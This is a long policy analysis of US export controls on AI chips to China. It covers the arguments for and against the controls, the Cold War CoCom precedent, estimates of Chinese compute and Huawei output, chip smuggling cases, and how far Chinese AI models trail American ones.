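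Nvidia reportedly spent $5 million lobbying against a bill that was close to Huang's own position. Senator Jim Banks had introduced the bill to stop the company from selling high-end chips to China while American customers were waiting for them. When Banks asked why Nvidia had lobbied against it, Huang said he didn't know the details of the bill.

A bigger problem for Huang is that China has to agree to be dependent. In an August 2026 filing cited by AsiaOne, Nvidia said that the Chinese government "restricted" sales of the H200 even though Washington had licensed some of them. Pottinger quotes Wei Shaojun, of China's semiconductor industry association, as saying in January that China imports technology to catch up better and eventually take the lead. By November Nvidia had announced that it was no longer shipping the H200 to China.

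Beijing's restriction on purchases means that the United States can't create dependence just by offering to sell. Huang could still be right about customers. Beijing would have no reason to restrict purchases that Chinese companies didn't want to make, so the restriction is some evidence that they still prefer Nvidia.

It is also unclear what purpose the dependence would serve. Louis-Vincent Gave, an investment analyst, compared the strategy to that of a drug dealer who gets China hooked, and "then once they're hooked up, we have power over them". That power comes from the threat to stop selling. Scharre wants the United States to keep that threat, but Huang wants to go on selling. A customer who takes the threat seriously will also pay for a second supplier.

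Feith also disputes measuring success by Nvidia's share of the Chinese market rather than America's share of the world market for AI. Chinese companies can use American chips to train better models and build better cloud services, then compete with American AI companies in other countries. Nvidia would gain from selling the chips, even though its American customers could lose business to Chinese competitors.

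### Sell the chips, keep the machines

James A. Lewis's CSIS commentary *The End of Export Controls* recommends selling China chips but not the technology to produce them. Lewis, who helped negotiate the Wassenaar Arrangement, the main international agreement on exports of arms and dual-use goods, thinks most controls on commercial technology backfire. In the early 2000s the US government tried to keep China "two generations behind" in processors, but sales of chips made in the billions were hard to restrict, and buyers could make do with older ones. The United States also banned exports of strong encryption until 1999, and foreign software companies took business from American ones while the ban lasted.

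Lewis makes an exception for chipmaking equipment. He says the equipment controls, which Japan and the Netherlands joined, set China back years, but that the chip restrictions have only made China try harder, through subsidies and espionage. He thinks Chinese buyers still prefer American chips but would find Chinese ones good enough if they had no choice. Like Lewis, Scharre objected to the chip ban in a January 2023 article, but he values chip sales partly because the United States could stop them later, and he has been less consistent about equipment controls.

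An example Lewis gives makes his exception for equipment harder to defend. In the 1980s, a Japanese company sold the Soviet Union machine tools that helped it build quieter submarines. Lewis says the United States responded by controlling its own toolmakers so tightly that most of them went out of business. Like the controls he now supports, those applied to production equipment. Triolo, in *Rethinking the "Small Yard, High Fence" Framework*, expects the current equipment controls to "cripple" American chip toolmakers in much the same way.

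The case for treating machines differently must rest on how hard they are to replace, and Bernstein's finding that equipment is among China's weak points supports Lewis. Allen and Feith would agree with him about the machines. Secretary of State Marco Rubio told senators in June 2026 that the equipment controls were crucial to keeping America's lead.

They disagree with Lewis about chips because they worry about what China could do with them before its own factories catch up. Lewis says that worry "reflects a misunderstanding" of AI technology but doesn't explain what the misunderstanding is. His dismissal is the weakest part of the commentary, given how much compute the leading models have needed since it was published.

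### Chokepoints wear out

Baums would distrust even the equipment exception. He writes that people who run chip companies see chipmaking as applied science, with more than one way to reach a result and no secret that protects anyone for long. Even ASML's executives, he says, think technological leadership is shorter-lived than policymakers believe. Customers respond to controls by "designing out" the controlled product, or changing their own designs so they no longer need it. Huawei did this with Qualcomm's phone chips, and Baums says Qualcomm would lose 60 million sales in 2024 as a result.

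He also concedes that China would keep designing out Western technology even if the United States lifted the controls. That weakens his case for lifting them, because the United States would need some other reason to give up whatever delay they still cause.

*Hard Then, Harder Now*, a 2025 study in the Texas National Security Review, looks for answers in the Cold War. From 1949 to 1994 the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan kept military technology from the Soviet bloc through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which was based on an informal agreement among its members rather than a treaty.

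CoCom's members meant to control only military goods, but their controls broadened because the same computers and machine tools had both military and civilian uses. In 1976 a Pentagon report argued for controlling the know-how to make products rather than the products themselves, and the Pentagon drew up a list covering fifteen broad fields. The report recommended controls even on computers for ordinary commercial use, on the grounds that using them would get the Soviets used to advanced technology. Longer lists were harder to enforce and gave allied companies more reasons to cheat.

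Toshiba in Japan supplied the machine tools in Lewis's example, and the Norwegian firm Kongsberg took part in the sale. In 1987, American analysts discovered that the sale had given Soviet submarines unexpectedly advanced propellers. The Soviet Union also got technology through spies, smugglers and third countries. Frustrated with enforcement, Washington applied its own controls to allied companies, which caused political crises with their governments.

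CoCom may still have been worth having. Philip Hanson, who studied how the Soviet Union acquired Western technology, concluded that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on the Soviet military. Maurice Mountain, who ran the Pentagon's export control effort, estimated in 1978 that the electronics controls had contributed to an American lead of about two to five years. The study stresses that the Soviet economy was bad at using the technology it got, so nobody can say how much of the lead came from the controls. Chinese companies use the technology they get much better than the Soviet economy did.

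CoCom had to watch many kinds of goods from many makers, while only one company makes EUV machines. *Hard Then, Harder Now* accepts that semiconductors are close to an ideal case for this sort of pressure. It still predicts that the controls will weaken, because Washington will be tempted to extend them too far and its allies have less to fear from China and more to lose from cutting trade.

Paul Triolo, a consultant on technology policy and China, thinks Washington has already extended the controls too far. He points out that the October 2022 rules treated 16- and 14-nanometre chips as advanced when leading manufacturers had moved on to 7 and 5. China retaliated in April 2025 by requiring licences to export seven rare earths and the magnets made from them, which American missile guidance systems need. The controls also made American engineers leave advanced Chinese plants, so the United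 States now knows less about what happens there. Triolo favours a limit that rises as chips improve, which would keep American companies in the Chinese market and restrict only the most advanced chips.

The alliance has held up better than the CoCom comparison might suggest. Kilcrease (2025), in *Choking on Export Controls*, calls the agreement with Japan and the Netherlands a political success, though neither country fully matched the American controls. For example, neither barred its citizens from working in advanced Chinese plants. Pottinger wants both countries to "level up". The MATCH Act would force them to if persuasion failed, but CoCom's experience suggests that applying American law to allies' companies is likely to lose their cooperation.

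### Where they part

In War on the Rocks, Emily Kilcrease, Scharre's colleague at CNAS, described the October 2022 policy as a bet that damaging China's technology now was worth more than keeping leverage for later. The bet depended on China being unable to recover by developing equivalents. She thought this was true in the short term, but that American chokepoints would become vulnerable over time.

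Leverage can also fade if it isn't used. YMTC was already preparing in 2019 for controls that didn't exist yet. Holding back controls makes sense only if sales slow such preparations substantially and a later American government would be willing to cut China off when it mattered more, such as in a crisis over Taiwan.

Most people in this debate now expect China to seek independence in chips whatever the United States does. They disagree about how much a ban speeds this up. The best test would be to let Chinese companies buy whatever chips they liked and see whether Huawei still got enough orders to improve. The H200 sales could have been a limited version of that test, but Beijing's restrictions spoiled it.

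Every position except unrestricted trade depends on enforcement. According to Mollman and Feldman, Huang admitted to the Senate that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia's chips into China, and said that "knowing your end users is a real problem". Feith counts smuggling as a sign that the controls are working. Smuggling does show that Chinese buyers badly want the chips, but each shipment that gets through weakens the controls. Nvidia has developed Fleet Intelligence to help locate its chips, though Huang said some customers and countries might not accept it. Chipmaking machines are easier to police than chips because they are large and few, but controlling them depends more on allies.

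The value of a short lead is also uncertain. Triolo says that the case for controls now rests on a theoretical future in which the first country to build superintelligent AI gains a decisive military advantage, and that no military has yet gained a decisive new capability from generative AI. *Hard Then, Harder Now* notes that the Soviet Union stayed dangerous for decades while trailing in technology. A lead of a few months could grow quickly if AI starts to speed up its own development. But a country that gets the same models several months late may not lose much if AI's military value comes mainly from armies learning to use it.

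## Have the controls slowed Chinese AI?

In late 2026 China had perhaps a seventh to a ninth of the AI compute of the United States, but its best models were only a few months behind. Defenders of the controls can cite the compute gap, while critics can point to how close the models are. Neither fact shows whether the controls slowed Chinese AI, because China might have had less compute than the United States even without them, and its models might have been better still with more chips.

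### How much compute China has

Analysts usually count AI compute in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the peak speed of one Nvidia H100 at 8-bit arithmetic, so a chip twice as fast counts as two.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (April 2025), a survey of more than 500 machines, found that about 75 per cent of their combined performance was in the United States and 15 per cent in China. It relies on public data, so it misses machines that their owners keep secret. It also assigns machines to countries by location, so chips in Malaysia don't count as Chinese even if a Chinese company rents all of them.

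Later estimates of the American advantage are higher than five to one. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, October 2026) put it at about nine to one. Two weeks later, the writer Dan Wang put it at roughly seven to one in the Hoover Institution's *America and China*. The gap may have grown, or the counting methods may differ. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington can't know how China uses its compute unless sellers have to identify their customers.

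China is shorter of chips than of data centres. In *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) mapped more than 1,000 Chinese data centres for the research firm SemiAnalysis and found over 24 gigawatts of capacity, against 56 gigawatts in the United States by the end of 2026. The United States has only 2.3 times as much capacity across data centres of all kinds, so much of the gap in AI compute comes from the chips inside them.

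In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) of the research group Epoch AI studied one of China's largest data center sites, Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. They bought satellite images and measured the cooling units on the roofs to estimate how much heat the units could remove, and so how much electricity the servers could use. Three heavily cooled buildings were running by August and a fourth was nearly ready. From Huawei's sales, they inferred that the three held about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips, each equivalent to 0.76 of an H100, and 8,000 older chips.

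That comes to 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000. The central estimate puts Horinger at about 7 per cent of the compute of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest in the world. Even the top of the interval would be only about 12 per cent. Cottier and Bye think two other Chinese sites may match or slightly exceed Horinger. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects 141,000 H100-equivalents at Horinger by early 2028. A country can spread its chips over many sites, so this comparison is more relevant to how large a single training run could be than to the national total.

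### What Huawei can make

SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips, has only DUV machines, and its best process in mass production is still 7-nanometre class. Epoch AI doesn't expect China to have its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030, and expects SMIC to get no further than the equivalent of 5 nanometres before then. Epoch AI's estimates for Huawei and Nvidia are as follows.

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
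|---|---|---|
| Transistors per mm², best process for 2026 chips | 113 million (SMIC) | 224 million (TSMC) |
| 4-bit operations per second, leading chip | 2 quadrillion (Ascend 950) | 13.5 quadrillion (B300) |
| AI chips, 2025 | 800,000 | 4.5 million |
| AI chips, 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| H100-equivalents, 2026 | 880,000 | 23 million |

Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, and each does roughly a seventh of the work. Somala and Bye (2026) put the resulting gap at about 25 to one in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, a summary from September. At the extremes of the confidence intervals, Huawei's share rises from under 4 per cent to 6. These figures are based on rated speeds, and Huawei's poorer software probably makes the real gap wider. For work limited by memory bandwidth, though, the better version of the Ascend 950 may match Nvidia's B300 per dollar.

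Chris McGuire, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, similarly estimated that the best American chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's and would be seventeen times as powerful by 2027. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, he adds that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 wouldn't bring Huawei to half of Nvidia's output. That looks too pessimistic, because a hundred times Huawei's 2026 output would be 88 million H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make just under 100 million in 2028.

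Memory is the tightest limit on Chinese AI chip production for now. Chinese firms bought more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks before the December 2024 controls, enough for one to two million Ascend chips, and Epoch AI expects the supply to run out in 2026. A teardown of the Ascend 910C found processor dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea. Much of what was counted as Chinese production in 2025 was therefore assembly of foreign parts.

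Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million chips in 2026, only about 240,000 of them with Chinese HBM. Another 750,000 would use slower, more ordinary memory, 430,000 would use the remaining stockpile and memory smuggled in 2025, and 80,000 would use newly smuggled HBM. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output could stay around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. On optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory makers, output would reach 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, still less than a fifth of what Nvidia should make in 2028.

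The effect of the controls is fairly easy to see here, because the parts and machines Huawei lacks are the ones on the control lists. In September 2026, Huawei shelved plans to sell its AI chips around the world because it couldn't make enough even for Chinese buyers, according to *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026).

Chinese labs have found Huawei's chips hard to train on. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on them with help from Huawei engineers, but couldn't complete a training run and went back to Nvidia chips. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* also blames Huawei's chips for delaying DeepSeek's next model, and adds that DeepSeek still used mostly Western hardware to run its models for users.

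Chinese developers have begun to run large models on Chinese chips. TechNode, a Chinese technology news site, reported in December 2026 that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips already handled substantial live traffic for DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash model. Serving a model is easier than training one, because small groups of chips can answer separate requests, while a training run needs thousands of chips to exchange results constantly for weeks. But Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines that claim. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for at least a few years, but says they could train on Chinese ones at a higher cost.

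### Chips that reached Chinese companies anyway

Licensed sales have added little since the H200 decision. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China by November 2026. That is about half of Horinger's capacity. McGuire had warned about three million in a single year, which would have given China more computing power than it could make itself until 2028 or 2029.

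Smuggling has probably added much more, though most of the large cases remain allegations. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with smuggling AI servers to China. A company in Bangkok reportedly received about $2.5 billion worth of the servers. Those servers would have needed over 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, and Thailand has only a few hundred in total. In Singapore the head of Aperia, an early Nvidia partner in the region, has pleaded not guilty to running a smuggling operation.

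Megaspeed, also in Singapore, reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, and rented many to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. US officials suspect that some of the chips ended up in China. When Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025, it couldn't find about 50,000 of them. Nvidia later said it had accounted for "substantially" all of the chips after visiting more warehouses. It told officials it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them said they didn't have Megaspeed's servers. Megaspeed denies smuggling.

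At least some banned chips are physically in China. Bonifacic (2026), in *Restricted NVIDIA chips were installed at a Chinese data center*, reports that Bloomberg traced one rack of Nvidia's GB300 chips in China to the server maker Gigabyte. Chinese financing documents also describe Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, renting banned Nvidia servers inside China, though Moonshot disputes the documents. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that researchers found signs of Blackwell chips in Chinese models, but this is weaker evidence of smuggling because a lab could have rented the same chips abroad.

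The largest estimate is from SemiAnalysis, whose *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) repeated on 4 December an earlier finding that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China. The public part of the evidence is trade statistics. China reports imports of Taiwanese servers worth 75 times what Taiwan reports shipping there, because China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it sends them. A server that goes from Taiwan to Malaysia and then to China appears only in the Chinese figure.

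That gap alone proves little, since ordinary servers can legally take the same route. The prices are stronger evidence, because servers reaching China through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, and SemiAnalysis argues that only AI servers cost that much. It counts at least $11 billion of such trade in 2026. The 1.5 gigawatt figure rests on private supply-chain data that outsiders can't check.

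Horinger calculates about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt. At that rate, 1.5 gigawatts would supply about 715,000, and more in practice because Nvidia's chips are more efficient. So if SemiAnalysis is right, smuggling has brought China compute comparable to everything Huawei will make in 2026.

Chinese companies may get even more compute by renting it abroad. In October, ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), relaying the South China Morning Post, estimated the foreign compute they use remotely at about a million H100s in 2026 and forecast 2.8 million by the end of 2027. BIS's November rule on remote access has put that forecast in doubt. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia has told manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to four South-East Asian countries, and that data centres with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips. They also note that a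 Chinese company can still legally build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad.

Grunewald thinks smuggled and rented chips probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. If so, they have nearly doubled the compute Chinese companies would otherwise have.

### Models a few months behind

DeepSeek trained V3, the basis for its reasoning model R1, on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips. It calculated its well-known training cost of $5.6 million by pricing about 2.8 million chip-hours at $2 each, leaving out earlier experiments and salaries. The H800 has a reduced transfer rate, so DeepSeek's engineers had to limit the data sent between chips.

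Critics of the controls cite this as proof that scarcity made Chinese engineers more efficient. Defenders reply that the H800 was legal for export until late 2023, so DeepSeek benefited from a gap in the rules. The defenders are right that results from such good chips don't show how a lab would do without them. But 2,048 chips is tiny compared with the shipments in the smuggling cases, and no realistic enforcement would keep every batch of that size out of China. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that controls affect a whole AI industry more than they affect individual training runs.

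By late 2026 the best Chinese model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared models whose weights anyone can download with the best closed models, counting the days an open model took to match a score that a closed one had already reached. On 3 December Kimi was 93 days behind. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind, although the controls don't limit how many American chips Amazon can buy.

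A single lag in days doesn't show how the gap varies over time and between fields. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reported in October that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had scored Kimi at 55, three points below the leader, Claude Opus 5.5. By early December, Kimi trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points on the firm's Intelligence Index, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Newer American models may account for the wider gap. In cybersecurity, Epoch AI estimated in October that open models lagged by six to seven months. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn that every benchmark belongs to a particular era of models, so no single one can track the gap over several years.

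### How the model gap stays small

In 2024, Scharre assumed that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given level of performance every 8.4 months. At that rate, a lab with a ninth of its rival's compute should be more than two years behind. A three-month lag would mean the rival has only 1.3 times as much compute, and a seven-month lag would mean 1.8 times as much.

Part of the explanation is that individual companies train the models, and both countries divide their chips among many users. Parrack puts a leading American lab's compute advantage over its Chinese counterpart at about 3.5 to one. Research also doesn't speed up in proportion to compute, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Parrack thinks 3.5 times the compute may make research only 1.9 times as fast.

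Even 3.5 to one would imply a lag of about 15 months on Scharre's assumption, so Chinese labs must be compensating in other ways. They train efficiently and can read what other labs publish, including each other. A lab that knows a method works can skip the failed experiments its inventors ran. It can also train its model on the answers of a stronger one, a method called distillation. Anthropic wants the US government to disrupt Chinese efforts to distil American models. It has an obvious interest in this, but distillation would help explain why Chinese labs stay close behind without taking the lead. Smuggled and rented chips narrow the gap further.

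Serving users also takes a great deal of compute, but if a Chinese lab publishes its model, other companies can run it on their own chips. Fireworks, which hosts open models, processes more than 40 trillion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) a day, according to Cloutier and colleagues. Publishing lets the lab reach foreign users without having the chips to serve them, though it gives up much of the revenue.

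The real gap may also be larger than the public one, because American labs don't release some of their best models. Parrack mentions that OpenAI cancelled a release in September 2026 over safety concerns. Chinese labs may have unreleased models too, but with less compute they probably have less to hold back.

### What China would have had without the controls

Nobody can observe how Chinese AI would have developed without the controls, but RAND judged in May 2025 that they had "substantially slowed" China's progress in both AI and semiconductors. The evidence is stronger for semiconductors, where a shortage of particular machines and memory limits output. At least three other causes could explain some of China's lag in AI models.

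Kyle Chan, in written testimony to the House select committee on China, attributed Chinese labs' shortage of compute to limited capital as well as export controls. Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025. Chinese policy matters too, including Beijing's restrictions on H200 purchases and its long-standing chip subsidies. American labs also had a head start that didn't come from the controls.

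*Why America Wins*, by the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, offers a rough way to separate the causes. The group tentatively estimates that the controls raise the cost of compute for Chinese companies by about 60 per cent. It also reports that American companies spent about four times as much on AI chips as Chinese companies in 2025. Multiplying the two gives an American advantage of 6.4 to one, close to the national estimates. Without the controls, the same spending would still leave a gap of four to one.

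This calculation probably understates the effect of the controls, because it treats spending as independent of them. A company that can't get good chips has less reason to budget for them, and it earns less because it can't serve as many users. If Nvidia chips had been freely available, Chinese companies might have spent far more. But they might also have raised less money from the government, which would not have feared being cut off.

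Chinese executives have described the shortage. DeepSeek has blamed the controls, and eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026) describes the country's technology leaders tempering expectations in January. Such statements are useful because executives know what their engineers lack, but they have reasons to exaggerate. They can cite scarcity to excuse a late model, support a request for subsidies or make a good result look more impressive. Some also have reasons to keep quiet, since complaining about Huawei's chips is awkward when China wants companies to buy them. Companies' actions are harder to fake, and according to Epoch AI, Chinese labs still choose Nvidia's hardware when they can get it.
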